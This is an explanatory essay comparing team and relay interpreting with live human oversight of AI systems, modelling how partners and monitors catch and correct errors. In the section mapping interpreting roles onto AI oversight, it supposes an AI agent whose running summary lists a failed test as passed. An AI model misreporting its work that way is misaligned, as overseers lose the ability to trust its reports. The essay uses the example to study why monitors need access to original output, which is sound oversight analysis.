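# Lessons from team interpreting for real-time human oversight of AI output

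## How interpreters work in pairs and in relay

In team interpreting, two or more interpreters share the same talk, hearing or meeting, so that one speaks or signs while another listens, helps and waits for a turn. In relay interpreting, one interpreter works from another interpreter's output, usually because nobody available knows both the speaker's language and the listener's. Conferences, courts and Deaf communities have relied on both arrangements for decades. Both are relevant to the newer job of overseeing AI in real time, in which a person watches a system's output as it appears and tries to catch mistakes before they do harm. Anyone setting up this kind of oversight has to decide who listens to what, who may interrupt, and how a correction reaches the audience, as interpreters have long had to do.

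### Two interpreters in one booth

In consecutive interpreting, the speaker stops after a passage or the whole speech, and the interpreter then interprets it with the help of notes. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking and has to make corrections along the way. The European Union, the world's largest employer of conference interpreters, mostly uses the simultaneous mode. Consecutive interpreting is slower, but the interpreter starts from a complete thought. For that reason, the *Deaf Interpreter Professional Practice Paper* (2025) associates it with greater accuracy. The paper is published by the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf (RID), the American association of sign language interpreters.

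Interpreters trail the speaker by a few seconds, a lag that interpreting scholars call ear-voice span. Dollerup, in *Relay in Translation*, recalls that around 1975 professionals at the European institutions put it at about five seconds, though it varies with the languages, the interpreter and the topic. During the lag, the interpreter is finishing one sentence aloud while listening to the next. Help with a word has to arrive within those few seconds to be useful.

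At a conference, the interpreter sits in a booth, a soundproof cabin with a view of the room, and works with headphones and a microphone. The interpreter uses a console to select which channel to hear and which language channel to speak on. "Booth" also means the group of interpreters who work into a given language, according to the *Glossary* of the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC). The Finnish booth, for example, is the group who interpret into Finnish.

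Interpreters normally work in teams of at least two. *Boothmates Forever* (Chmiel, 2008) describes the usual pattern, in which the pair swap every thirty minutes or so because the work is tiring, in sessions of no more than about three hours. Whoever is interpreting at a given moment is the active interpreter, and the other is the partner, or boothmate. Working in pairs means that an event in several languages can need many interpreters. In one case from AIIC's *Organising a multilingual event*, a Spanish carmaker is presenting a new model to journalists from Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Nobody will ask questions, so all the interpreting is out of Spanish, but the event still needs eight interpreters.

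The partner customarily keeps working while off the microphone. Chmiel notes that trainers teach students to keep following the speaker, look up terms, and write down whatever the context cannot supply. Numbers are the standard example, because an interpreter who misses a verb can often work it out from the rest of the sentence but cannot recover a figure like 3,600 that way. Names and rare words cause similar trouble, and all such items are called problem triggers. The partner therefore writes the figure on a pad for the active interpreter to read.

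Offering this help requires tact. Chmiel cites a trainer who warns that unsolicited help may do more harm than indifference. The European Commission's *Legislation, standards and ethics* says that interpreters should know when and how to offer help, should not force it on a colleague, and should not be offended if the colleague declines. The partner can therefore advise the interpreter at the microphone but not overrule them, and will take over in half an hour.

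Courts need something more formal, because an interpreter's mistake can end up in the trial record. NAJIT (2026), the American association of court interpreters and translators, wants a team for any legal proceeding that may involve more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting, or more than 60 minutes of consecutive. Its guidelines have the pair agree on hand signals beforehand, with meanings such as "need terminology", "let's switch" and "a correction may be needed". The active interpreter decides when to hand over, and the partner waits for the signal. Meanwhile the partner listens to both languages. On hearing a significant error, the partner asks the judge for permission to confer, the two interpreters decide together whether the record needs a correction, and one of them announces it in the name of the team. (Some courts go further and appoint a separate monitor with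 power to correct.)

### Sign language teams and Deaf interpreters

Teams of two hearing sign language interpreters work in much the same way. In *Deaf-Hearing Interpreter Teams*, Bentley-Sassaman and Dawson (2012) call the two positions "on" and "off" and describe a switch after about 20 minutes. RID's *Standard Practice Paper on Team Interpreting* (1996) gives a range of 20 to 30 minutes. The physical strain of signing is another reason to rotate.

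A feed is a word or sign that the partner passes to the active interpreter for use in the interpretation. Grossmont-Cuyamaca Community College District's *Team Interpreting*, instructions for interpreters in college classes, asks partners to feed any missed signs or content and to keep it brief. A feed can't convey everything a partner notices. According to the National Consortium of Interpreter Education Centers' *American Sign Language Interpreter Teams* (2010), a fact sheet about legal settings, the partner sometimes signs or speaks discreetly to the active interpreter at once, and sometimes writes a note to discuss at the break. In rare cases, typically while a deaf witness is testifying, the two ask permission to stop and confer.

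A team of a Deaf and a hearing interpreter has no "off" position at all. A Deaf interpreter is a Deaf person with lifelong fluency in one or more signed languages who interprets professionally. Courts and hospitals bring one in when, for instance, a deaf client comes from abroad and does not know American Sign Language (ASL), or when a hearing interpreter who learned ASL as an adult lacks the fluency the case demands. Bentley-Sassaman and Dawson set out the path of a message:

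1. The hearing client speaks English.
2. The hearing interpreter signs the message to the Deaf interpreter.
3. The Deaf interpreter recasts it in a form that the deaf client will understand, if necessary with gestures, props or drawings.
4. The deaf client's answer comes back along the same path in reverse, and the hearing interpreter speaks it.

The two interpreters also have to check each other's accuracy. Hanquet, Meurant and Etienne (2024) describe partners in such teams in Belgium who listen or look, work out the meaning and monitor their colleague at the same time. Checking is easier for the hearing interpreter, who has heard the English and can see how the Deaf interpreter renders it. The Deaf interpreter sees only what the hearing interpreter signs, and has to judge from that and the client's face whether something is missing. Mathers (2014), in *Deaf Interpreters*, mentions that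 some Deaf interpreters work from live captions instead of a hearing interpreter's signing.

### A Czech speech reaches a Finnish listener

The best-known relays are in the European Union, whose 24 official languages make 552 combinations of source and target language (24 × 23). No booth covers all 23 of the other languages, so the European Parliament routes many speeches through English, French or German, and other booths interpret from that version (European Parliament, 2019). In *Los intérpretes checos en las instituciones europeas a los quince años*, Čeňková (2019) describes how this works for Czech, from her own experience in the booth. EU interpreters normally work into their mother tongue, but few colleagues in other booths know Czech, so the Czech interpreters also work from Czech into English, French or German, which is called working in retour.

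Suppose a Czech delegate announces that a fishing quota will fall by 14 per cent. A Czech interpreter says this in English. An interpreter in the Finnish booth listens to the English channel, as the English-speaking delegates do, and interprets it into Finnish. The Czech interpreter is called the pivot, and the Finnish interpreter is called the relay-taker.

Suppose the pivot says "forty" by mistake. The pivot's partner in the booth can hear both the Czech and the English, and is the one person well placed to notice. The relay-taker could switch to the original sound but usually cannot understand it, and so hears a normal English sentence about a cut of 40 per cent. The relay-taker's own partner hears the same sentence and may write "40" on the pad to help. The Finnish delegate then hears the wrong number in fluent Finnish, even though everyone in the Finnish booth has done the job well.

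Some interpreters don't need the relay. Čeňková reports that many colleagues, including some who work into Finnish, have spent years learning the languages of the newer member states and can work directly from Czech. The rest have to trust the pivot, as Linkterpreting, a training site at the University of Vigo, tells students, though it adds that the pivot has already dealt with the speaker's idioms. Dollerup points out that if other interpreters are rendering the same Czech speech into French and German, the relay-taker can pick whichever version seems best. The relay-taker is still working from an interpretation, however, and the listener, who hears only the final version, can seldom do more than vaguely suspect that something is wrong.

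Relay also increases the delay. Dollerup quotes from memory a British journalist's account of how listeners reacted to a joke in the parliamentary chamber in the 1970s. The French and the Belgians laughed first, then the British, Dutch and Italians, and finally the Danes. Most Danish interpreters did not know French at the time and were working from the English interpretation. If each link added five seconds, the Danes were about ten seconds behind the speaker.

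A pivot speaks to two audiences, the delegates on that channel and the colleagues who interpret from it. According to Čeňková, these colleagues need clear and unambiguous speech, finished sentences, and an audible boundary between points. Occasionally they are the only audience, and Válková (2018), in *Relay interpreting*, uses the term "dummy booth" for a pivot that only bridges two other languages. Courts also use relay, often with consecutive interpreting. At a Danish murder trial in 1998, one interpreter translated a witness's statement from Thai into English, and another translated it from English into Danish for the jury.

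### Four jobs for a second person

The word "support" covers four jobs that differ in what they demand and in whom they help.

**Relieve.** The second person takes over so that the first can rest. The second person must be competent and have followed the discussion closely enough to pick it up mid-debate, but nobody has to notice an error.

In a **prompt**, the partner supplies an item before or while the active interpreter says it. The "14" on the pad is a prompt if it arrives in time. The audience never learns that the active interpreter had help. The partner has to hear the original and supply that one item faster than the active interpreter, who is busy with everything else.

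Once the interpreter has said "forty", the partner's note on the pad can only lead to a correction, which repairs something the audience received in the wrong form or did not receive at all. This requires the partner to have heard both the original speech and the interpretation. Somebody also has to tell the audience, which takes time, is a little embarrassing, and in court may require the judge's permission.

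The second person can judge the work afterwards, during a break or when the assignment has ended. NAJIT recommends a debriefing on difficult terms and on what each member could do differently. This review has no time pressure and may benefit the next audience, but it doesn't correct what the current audience misunderstood, such as the Finnish delegate's mistaken belief that the cut is 40 per cent.

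NAJIT expects the partner who is not interpreting to keep time for the switch, research terms, listen for errors and take notes for the debriefing. It describes this role as less demanding than the active one and a chance to recharge, but insists that the partner stay fully engaged. These expectations are hard to reconcile because catching a wrong number takes the same attention that the partner is supposed to be resting.

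### The same roles around an AI system

Live oversight means that a person checks AI output while the system is producing it, or just before it takes effect. For example, in machine captioning, software turns speech into text on a screen, and a person who can hear the speaker fixes wrong words. In machine interpreting, a system translates the speech and delivers it as a synthetic voice or as captions, and a person follows along to catch mistranslations. People can also oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. A person watches those actions and can step in.

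Each of these has a producer, a monitor (the person assigned to check), a recipient, and some channel through which a correction can travel.

| Setting | Producer | Monitor | Recipient | Channel for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference booth | Active interpreter | Partner | Delegates on that channel | Pad or whisper; the active interpreter repairs aloud |
| Court team | Active interpreter | Partner | Judge, parties, trial record | Request to confer, then a statement on the record |
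| Relay | Pivot | Pivot's partner | Delegates on the pivot's channel; relay-taker and that booth's listeners | The pivot repairs aloud and the relay-taker passes it on |
| Machine captions | Speech recognition software | Person who hears the speaker | Readers | Edit to the text |
| Machine interpreting | Translation system | Person who knows both languages | Listeners or readers | Edited caption, spoken interruption, or a switch to a human interpreter |
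| AI agent | The agent | Person watching its actions | Whoever the actions affect | Refusal of approval, new instruction, stop, undo |

The comparison between team interpreting and AI oversight is inexact in places. A booth partner offers help to the interpreter producing the output, who can ignore it, whereas a caption editor changes the text directly. Software does not need a rest every half hour, but the person watching it may, so relief means one monitor taking over from another. Booth partners also swap roles, which a monitor and a captioning system cannot do. Prompting can mean loading a list of names into the system before an event or giving an agent an instruction before its next step. An agent can also be made to wait for approval, which gives its monitor as much time as the task allows. A booth partner has only the lag between the speech and its interpretation, because a conference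 speaker does not wait.

The most important thing to know about any monitor is how much of the original that person can see or hear. Pöchhacker's *Relay interpreting* discusses live text produced with speech recognition as a possible extension of relay. A caption editor who hears the speaker is in the position of a boothmate. Someone who checks machine interpreting from Czech into English without knowing Czech is in the position of the relay-taker, and can spot a garbled sentence but not a fluent one with the wrong number in it. The same can happen with an AI agent if the monitor reads only the agent's running summary of its own work, which corresponds to the pivot's English. If the summary lists a failed test as passed, the monitor will find out only by opening the test results, which correspond to the Czech speech.

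## Theory of what a second listener can correct and how errors pass along a chain

A partner can correct an error only after noticing it, and only while the active interpreter still has the time and attention to use the help. Both conditions depend on how much attention each interpreter has to spare, which is the subject of one of the best-known theories in interpreting research.

### Why interpreters miss easy items

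In the early 1980s the interpreter and researcher Daniel Gile began developing "effort models" to account for errors that he could not blame on weak language skills, ignorance of the subject or a bad speaker. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, describes three efforts that go on at once. The interpreter listens to the speech and analyses it, keeps in short-term memory whatever still has to be said, and produces speech in the other language. Coordinating the three takes attention as well, so that

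total demand = listening + memory + production + coordination

The plus signs are loose, since the efforts may share some mental resources, but taking on another effort never makes the total smaller.

Gile's tightrope hypothesis is that interpreters work close to the limit of their capacity most of the time. A long name or a moment of poorly divided attention then pushes them over it, and they make a mistake on something they could have interpreted easily a minute earlier.

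To test this, Gile had ten professionals interpret into French a 100-second answer that Kodak's new chief executive gave at a press conference. He supplied the translation of its one technical term. He counted only flagrant errors and omissions, checked his judgement with at least two other interpreters, and found 17 places where somebody had gone wrong. At eight of the 17, only one or two of the ten had gone wrong, whereas a problem in the text itself should have affected the others too. The ten then immediately interpreted the answer again. Gile could check at least part of the second attempt for nine of them, and six had made a new error in something they had got right the first time. One had correctly said "perhaps in a totally different way" in the first attempt but changed "perhaps" to "certainly" in the second.

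A lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain that. But the test was small and didn't directly measure how much attention anyone was using, and interpreters may have relaxed because they were hearing the speech for the second time.

The models also explain why an error can appear a sentence after its cause, which Gile calls a failure sequence. Suppose a delegate mentions the Pacific Islands Development Commission, the kind of name that gave interpreters trouble in one of Gile's earlier studies, and then says that the fishing quota will fall by 14 per cent. The interpreter concentrates on the name and gets it right, but barely hears the next few words and says "forty" instead of "fourteen". The transcript would show a mistake only in the easy sentence, even though the difficult name caused it. The partner could have helped most by writing down the name. Direct evidence for such sequences is thin.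 Gile describes a 1996 thesis by Martin Granacher, who found errors in students' interpreting at and after likely trouble spots, but the students' own accounts did not clearly confirm the connection.

Interpreters sometimes omit material by choice rather than because of overload. Korpal (2012), in *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act*, padded two speeches with repetitions, digressions and fillers, and had eleven trainees and six professionals interpret them. Of 19 dispensable passages, the trainees left out about eight when the speech was slow and ten when it was fast. The professionals left out seven and nine, a difference that was not statistically significant in so small a group. When asked why they omitted material, both groups rated their reasons near the middle of a scale from overload to deliberate choice.

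One of the fillers Korpal planted was "Let's concentrate on that for a moment", while Gile counted the omission of "let's concentrate on that" as an error. Researchers who disagree about whether such an omission is an error will also disagree about an interpreter's error rate, and a partner who supplies the missing phrase may be either helping or interfering.

*The Effort Models of Interpreting as a Didactic Construct* (Gile, 2021) presents the models as teaching tools, and they do not quantify anyone's capacity. *Cognitive load and cognitive effort* (Gieshoff and Hunziker Heeb, 2023) describes rival load models, which focus on the task and how much its parts interfere with one another. On this view, the form of the help also matters, because a whisper competes with the voice in the headphones and a number written on a pad does not.

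On either view, a partner who is not speaking has attention to spare, because the production effort and most of the work of coordination are gone. Chmiel quotes Gile's description of the partner as "a major asset" to the active interpreter. How much attention is left over depends on the partner's task. To prompt the interpreter by writing down numbers, the partner needs to follow only the speaker. Catching errors is harder because the partner has to follow two voices in two languages, one a few seconds behind the other, and hold each piece of the original in memory until its translation arrives. The partner may also be busy preparing. In Chmiel's survey, 92% of the interpreters used their half hour off the microphone for last-minute preparation when documents arrived late.

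### What speakers catch for themselves

The active interpreter is also listening, and corrects some errors without help. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, proposed that speakers check their own speech in the same way they understand other people's. In this proposed "perceptual loop", speakers listen to their words and to the inner speech that comes just before them, work out the meaning, and compare it with what they meant to say. When the two don't match, they usually break off at once and start again, as in "to the ye-, to the orange node".

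His evidence came from 53 Dutch speakers who described patterns of coloured dots. They named the wrong colour 472 times and corrected themselves 218 times, or 46%. The rate was 57% for colour words at the end of a phrase and as low as about 15% for those further from the end, which suggests that people listen to themselves more closely as they finish a phrase. Speakers may also have noticed some errors without correcting them. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, report that speakers correct a similar share of wrong words in everyday speech, between 50 and 63%. They add that people detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own.

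Interpreters have a further disadvantage. *Speech errors in consecutive interpreting* points out that an ordinary speaker knows what they meant to say, but an interpreter gets the message from someone else and may have misunderstood it. An interpreter who mishears "fourteen" as "forty" and says "forty" has said what they intended, so the loop has nothing to detect. A partner who heard "fourteen" can compare the interpretation with what they heard. This is the best theoretical reason for having a second listener, and it applies only if that person heard the original.

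A listener has no access to the speaker's intentions. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020) describes Levelt's account, in which listeners compare what they hear with a discourse model, their running picture of what the speaker is talking about. A boothmate builds this picture from the original speech, while a relay-taker builds it from the pivot's words. The relay-taker would therefore notice if the pivot mistakenly reported a quota cut of 140 per cent, which is impossible, but not one of 40 per cent.

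Psychologists disagree about whether speakers check their inner speech by "listening" to it. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a woman who had lost almost all ability to understand speech, yet tried to correct many of her own sound errors while ignoring her errors of meaning. This is hard to explain if all checking depends on comprehension. Pickering and Garrod (2014), in *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models*, propose instead that speakers predict what they are about to say and compare the result with the prediction, and that listeners do the same for the person speaking. If so, an interpreter's partner would compare the interpreter's version with the one the partner had predicted. Real errors would stand out, but so might a good translation that the partner did not expect.

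### From a wrong word to a repair

To repair an error, the partner has to notice it, decide it is worth raising, and signal it, and the active interpreter then has to act on the signal. Any of these steps can fail. The partner may miss the error while reading the next speech, or may notice it and keep quiet. In Chmiel's survey, 47% of respondents said they rarely, very rarely or never point out a colleague's mistakes. Even a willing partner may be too slow. Levelt supposes that speakers stop within about a fifth of a second of noticing a slip, whereas a partner has to compare two languages and write something down. By the time the note is written, the interpreter may be a sentence further on or too busy to look at it.

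Six quantities are enough to calculate what the audience is left with. The values in the last column are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of items that the active interpreter would get wrong without help | 0.10 |
| d | Share of those errors that the partner notices | 0.6 |
| t | Share of noticed errors that the partner signals in time | 0.5 |
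| u | Share of those signals that the active interpreter takes up correctly | 0.8 |
| f | Share of correct items on which the partner intervenes anyway | 0.02 |
| h | Share of those needless interventions that make a correct item wrong | 0.3 |

A partner who decides to say nothing has not signalled in time, so t covers both the decision and the signal.

Take a speech with 1,000 items. The active interpreter would get 100 of them wrong. The partner notices 60 of these and signals 30 in time, and the active interpreter puts 24 right, which leaves 76. Of the 900 correct items, the partner interferes with 18 and spoils about five. The audience ends up with about 81 wrong items. In general,

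residual error = e(1 − dtu) + (1 − e)fh

and with the example values

0.10 × (1 − 0.24) + 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.076 + 0.0054 = 0.0814, or about 8.1%.

This partner notices most of the errors, but the pair corrects just under a quarter of them because the losses at each step compound. With the other values fixed, the share corrected depends on t as follows.

| Share signalled in time (t) | Residual error |
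|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% |
| 0.25 | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 5.7% |

If every useful signal comes too late, the audience is slightly worse off than with no partner, because the needless interventions still do damage. The partner is worth having only when t exceeds about 11%. In this example, perfect timing would reduce the residual error more than perfect noticing, which would bring it down to 6.5%, or perfect uptake, which would bring it down to 7.5%. When an AI agent has to wait for approval, its monitor's t is close to 1.

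Whether the partner helps also depends on the producer's own error rate. If the active interpreter gets only 1% of items wrong and everything else stays the same, the partner raises the error rate to about 1.4%, because there are far more correct items to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Below an error rate of about 2.4%, the audience would be better off without this partner. People presumably interfere less with a colleague who rarely makes mistakes, which would lower f, but anyone who assigns a monitor to an accurate machine should check that the monitor also interferes less.

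The formula can overstate how much the partner helps in two ways. It treats a corrected item as if it had always been right, although the audience believed for several seconds that there was a 40 per cent cut. It also counts harm only to the item the partner intervenes on. If Gile is right about saturation, an interpreter who reads a note may correct the number but lose the verb that follows. Experiments with prompts can measure the net effect if researchers score the rest of the speech as well as the prompted items.

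### Two monitors with the same blind spots

Adding another monitor looks like an easy way to raise d. If each of two monitors misses 40% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, then both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In practice they are likely to miss some of the same errors. Suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to both, perhaps because the microphone cut out, and that each monitor independently misses a quarter of the rest:

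- One monitor alone misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, or 40%.
- Both together miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, or 25%.

A third monitor of the same kind would reduce this to about 21%, and adding more could not bring it below 20%. To go lower, someone would need to see or hear something the others can't, such as the speaker's written text.

The second monitor also intervenes needlessly. If these interventions fall on different items from the first monitor's, f almost doubles, to about 0.04. With d at 0.75 and everything else as before, the residual error falls from 8.14% to 8.07%, which hardly justifies paying a second monitor. Even this small gain assumes that each monitor works as hard with a partner as alone.

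Gile's ten interpreters give a rough idea of how much people's misses overlap. On average, each missed 36% of the 17 items. Gile did not calculate the overlap, but his published results for each interpreter and item show that when one interpreter missed an item, another chosen at random also missed it 43% of the time. The gap between the two figures is modest, but it would be wider if the list included the items that all ten got right. All ten were also talking while they listened. Partners who only listen should have fewer lapses of attention, so a larger share of what they still miss would be difficult for anyone.

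Two people can also make the same mistake. Three of the ten rendered "the imaging side of Kodak" as "Kodak's image". If one of those three had been interpreting and another checking, the error could easily have gone uncorrected.

### What survives a chain

In a relay, the relay-taker can pass on only what the pivot has said or what can be worked out from it. Suppose that each interpreter loses or distorts a share p of the items that arrive intact, regardless of what happened earlier. After one link, 1 − p of the items survive. The next interpreter keeps the same share of those, and so on, so that after n links

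survival = (1 − p)^n

If p, the share of items lost at each link, is 10%, 90% of the items survive one link, 81% survive two and 73% survive three. A Czech speech that reaches a Finnish listener through English passes through two links.

The formula assumes that the relay-taker finds the pivot's English as difficult as the pivot found the Czech, but the English may be easier if the pivot has finished the speaker's broken sentences and cut the digressions. If the two links lose different shares, p₁ and p₂, the share that survives both is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For example, if simplifying raises the pivot's loss from 10% to 14% but lowers the relay-taker's from 10% to 3%, the Finnish listener gets 0.86 × 0.97, or 83%, instead of 81%. Delegates listening to the English, however, get 86% instead of 90%. If the pivot instead conveys 90% but mumbles or leaves sentences hanging, and the relay-taker loses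 15% of that, only 77% reaches the Finnish listener.

The relay-taker may also restore some of what the pivot lost. Call r the share of lost items that the relay-taker recovers from context and renders correctly. Then

survival after two links = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + p₁r

With both losses at 10% and r at 0.3, survival rises from 81% to 84%. If every later interpreter could do the same, survival along a long chain would level off at about 75% instead of falling towards zero. This estimate is optimistic because each loss also removes some of the context the next interpreter would need to guess what was missing.

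A relay-taker can restore a missing verb more easily than a missing figure. A wrong figure is harder still to correct, because a sentence that says "forty" sounds complete even when the number is wrong. For such substitutions, r is close to zero, so an average r for a whole speech would hide the errors that matter most.

Some items may also be hard for everyone. If 10% of a speech is so difficult that any interpreter would lose it, and nobody ever loses the rest, then the pivot loses that 10%, the relay-taker loses nothing more, and 90% survives however long the chain is. Overlap between people's errors therefore reduces both the benefit of an extra monitor and the harm from an extra link. Only measurements of real relays, such as Mackintosh's, can show which of these patterns prevails.

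### Data needed to fit the formulas

Estimating e, d, t and u would require synchronized recordings of the original speech, the interpretation and the partner's signals. These recordings would miss errors that the partner noticed but chose not to signal, so the partner would also have to press a hidden button at each suspected error, or review the recording afterwards and report what they had noticed. Pressing the button would take some attention.

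The effect of prompts is also hard to measure, because when the partner writes "14" and the active interpreter says "fourteen", nobody can tell whether the interpreter needed the note. Researchers would have to withhold prompts at random and compare the results. The same comparison would show whether reading notes causes errors in the following sentence, and it would give h if the researchers also scored correct items on which the partner intervened.

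Judges would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an error. Gile warns that raters differ widely and that what looks like an error in a transcript may be acceptable when spoken. It would help to score numbers, names and negations separately from fillers that an interpreter might reasonably leave out.

Measuring overlap would require several monitors to check the same recording without seeing each other's marks. Measuring how errors pass along a chain would require tracking each item from the original speech through the pivot to the relay-taker, and having other interpreters work directly from the same speech for comparison. It would also help to have relay-takers of similar skill interpret both a pivot's ordinary version and a deliberately simplified one. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a low loss at the second step was due to the pivot's clarity or the relay-taker's ability.

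## Experiments on prompts given to an interpreter by a partner or a machine

Chmiel, Spinolo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of remote interpreting settings on interpreter experience and performance*, had a trained interpreter play the partner and follow a script that supplied some items and withheld others. In other experiments, software recognises the speaker's words and shows numbers, names or whole sentences on the interpreter's screen. Correct prompts of either kind raise accuracy considerably. The machine experiments put interpreters in much the same position as a person overseeing an AI system. The interpreters have a second or two to decide whether to believe what is on the screen, usually while talking.

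### A partner with a script

Thirty-six professional interpreters with an average of 14 years' experience took part, 21 working from English into Polish and 15 from Spanish into Italian. Each interpreted three recorded speeches of about 16 minutes on how EU countries were carrying out environmental policy. Chmiel and colleagues wrote 100 problem triggers into every speech: 70 numbers, 20 names and 10 rare words. The acting partner wrote down 55 of them, including 35 numbers, 10 names and all 10 rare words. She gave no other prompts, even if the interpreter was struggling or asked for one. The interpreters believed she was helping as a partner normally would.

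The partner's setup changed from speech to speech, in random order. For one speech she sat beside the interpreter and wrote on a notepad. For another she was in a separate room and typed into a chat window. For a third she also typed from a separate room, but the two could see and hear each other through a private video link called a virtual booth.

The interpreters got 87% of the prompted items right and 68% of the others. The partner's location mattered much less. Accuracy was 80% with her in the room, 80% in the virtual booth and 78% with chat alone. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about two items in a speech. Interpreters also thought they had done worse with chat alone. They did not report more mental demand, time pressure, effort or anxiety in any one setting, although Chmiel and colleagues had expected chat to be the hardest. Eye tracking showed that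 interpreters spent 0.5% of their time looking at their partner and 3.8% looking at themselves, so being able to see her probably doesn't explain any benefit of the virtual booth.

If the prompts caused the whole 19-point gap, they added about ten correct items per speech (19% of 55). However, the partner worked from a list chosen in advance, and Chmiel and colleagues do not report rotating it so that an item prompted for one interpreter went unprompted for another. The two percentages therefore describe different items, and some of the gap could be due to the prompted items being easier.

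The mix of item types, at least, does not explain the difference in accuracy between prompted and unprompted items. All the rare words were prompted, and interpreters got only 67% of them right, which lowers the prompted average. Without the rare words, each group consists of 35 numbers and 10 names, and accuracy calculated from the published averages is about 91% with a prompt and 68% without. Some numbers and names are harder than others, though. Chmiel and colleagues matched the three speeches for the complexity of their numbers and the length of their names, but that doesn't guarantee a match between the prompted and unprompted items within a speech.

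The interpreters also had a partner for every speech, so the 68% comes from items where they expected help and didn't get it. Someone who waits for a note that never arrives may do worse than someone working alone, in which case the gap overstates how much the prompts helped.

The experiment leaves out most of what can go wrong with a prompt. The partner was always right because she had the script, whereas in real work a partner has to hear the number correctly. She supplied only isolated items, and never pointed out a missed "not" or helped the interpreter follow an argument.

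She also made no corrections, because her notes did not depend on what the interpreter said. The experiment is good evidence that prompts help, but it does not estimate how many errors a partner detects after the audience has heard them, or how many of those the pair can still correct.

### A screen that shows numbers

Computer-assisted interpreting, the use of software to support a human interpreter, began largely with glossaries that the interpreter had to search. In *Interpreters in the loop*, Du and Muñoz Martín (2025) compared glossary software with Excel lists among 22 trainees and found that the software improved performance, though how much depended on the setting, the task and the person. With speech recognition, the interpreter no longer has to search, because the system processes the speaker's voice and displays items without waiting for a request, as a partner would.

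Before a suitable system existed, Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq tested this idea with a simulation made from PowerPoint slides, which they describe in a chapter of *Interpreting and technology* (Fantinuoli, 2018). Someone advanced the slides by hand as soon as the speaker finished saying a number, so the display was almost immediate and always right. The screen showed the three most recent numbers in large digits, without units.

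Ten postgraduate interpreting students worked into Dutch, seven from French and three from German. Each interpreted four speeches with 20 numbers apiece, the first two without the screen and the last two with it. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 86.5%, with errors falling from 174 in 400 to 54. Every student made at least 43% fewer errors. The largest gain was on complex whole numbers such as 65,400, where accuracy rose from 32% to 82%.

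Because the screen always came in the second half, practice may account for some of the improvement, although the speeches in that half were slightly faster, which should have made them harder. The size of the gain also depends on the scoring. Desmet and colleagues counted an approximation, such as "around 50" for 47, as an error, though they accept that it can be a deliberate tactic. The students approximated 39 times without the screen and four times with it. If those approximations count as correct, accuracy rose from 66% to 87.5%, a gain of 21 points instead of 30.

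The students left out 39 of the 400 numbers even with the right number on the screen in front of them. Desmet and colleagues suggest that some passages were so dense that the students had to drop something. Alternatively, the students may have listened less carefully because they were relying on the screen, and then had a number without knowing what it measured. Two students said that the screen sometimes distracted them from the rest of the speech.

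The chapter also reviews two laboratory studies in which professionals working alone got between 30% and 43% of numbers wrong. A study of recordings from the European Parliament found an error rate near 18%. Desmet and colleagues think the rate may have been lower because partners in the Parliament's booths wrote the numbers down, but the recordings cannot confirm this. Interpreters at real meetings may also have had documents or known the subject better.

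### How late a prompt can arrive

A prompt has to arrive within the interpreter's lag, and a speech recognition system needs time to process a word and display it. Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, looked for the longest delay that interpreters can tolerate. Eight Italian students interpreted a seven-minute recording of an English speech in which a beep replaced each of the 25 numbers, so they had to read the numbers from a screen. Each number appeared one second after its beep in the first part of the speech, and the delay grew by a second in each new part, up to five.

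The interpreters coped well with delays of up to three seconds, scoring between 97% and 99% on the numbers, compared with 93% at four seconds and 95% at five. Their delivery suffered more than their accuracy. They stumbled over about 6% of the numbers at three seconds and 26% at four (judging by the percentages, two numbers and nine). At five seconds they also sometimes lost track of what the numbers referred to, getting this right 86% of the time, compared with 100% at three seconds.

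Three evaluators also scored the whole passage around each number. Accuracy for these passages was highest with a two-second delay, slightly lower from three seconds, and clearly lower at five. Fantinuoli and Montecchio conclude that interpreters can handle a three-second delay without serious harm. In earlier studies they cite, the average lag is two to three seconds, and the speech recognition tools that researchers had tested by then took less than two.

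The delay only increased, so its effect is hard to separate from those of tiredness, practice and differences between the passages. The beeps are a bigger departure from ordinary work. A student who has heard no number has every reason to wait for one, but an interpreter who has heard "fourteen", or thinks so, may well say it at once. A display that arrives after that can only confirm the number or lead to a correction. A three-second delay may be fine for a prompt but leave very little time to correct an error.

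### Captions of the whole speech

Some tools display everything the speaker says. *Automatic speech recognition in the booth* (Defrancq and Fantinuoli, 2021) tested a working system, InterpretBank, which produced a running transcript with the numbers highlighted. Its precision was 96%, and it was fast enough to fit within the interpreters' lag behind the speaker. The interpreters had never used such a system, but they did better with it on almost every type of number.

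The participants consulted the transcript for only just over half of the numbers, but Defrancq and Fantinuoli still found some evidence of overreliance. Both findings can be true, because an interpreter can ignore the screen for an easy date and then depend on it entirely for a long figure.

Su and Li (2025), in *Eye-tracking visual attention of professional interpreters during technology-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, report that accuracy on numbers in that experiment was highest when the interpreters visibly turned to the transcript. But the interpreters chose when to look, so the comparison may overstate how much the transcript helped. If they looked when they had attention to spare, they might have done well on those numbers anyway. The comparison instead understates the benefit if they looked when they were in trouble.

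In their own experiment, Su and Li showed professional interpreters a transcript in the speaker's language beside a machine translation of it. The interpreters gave more of their attention to the transcript. An interpreter who reads a transcript still has to translate it, whereas one who reads out the machine translation can do little more than check it.

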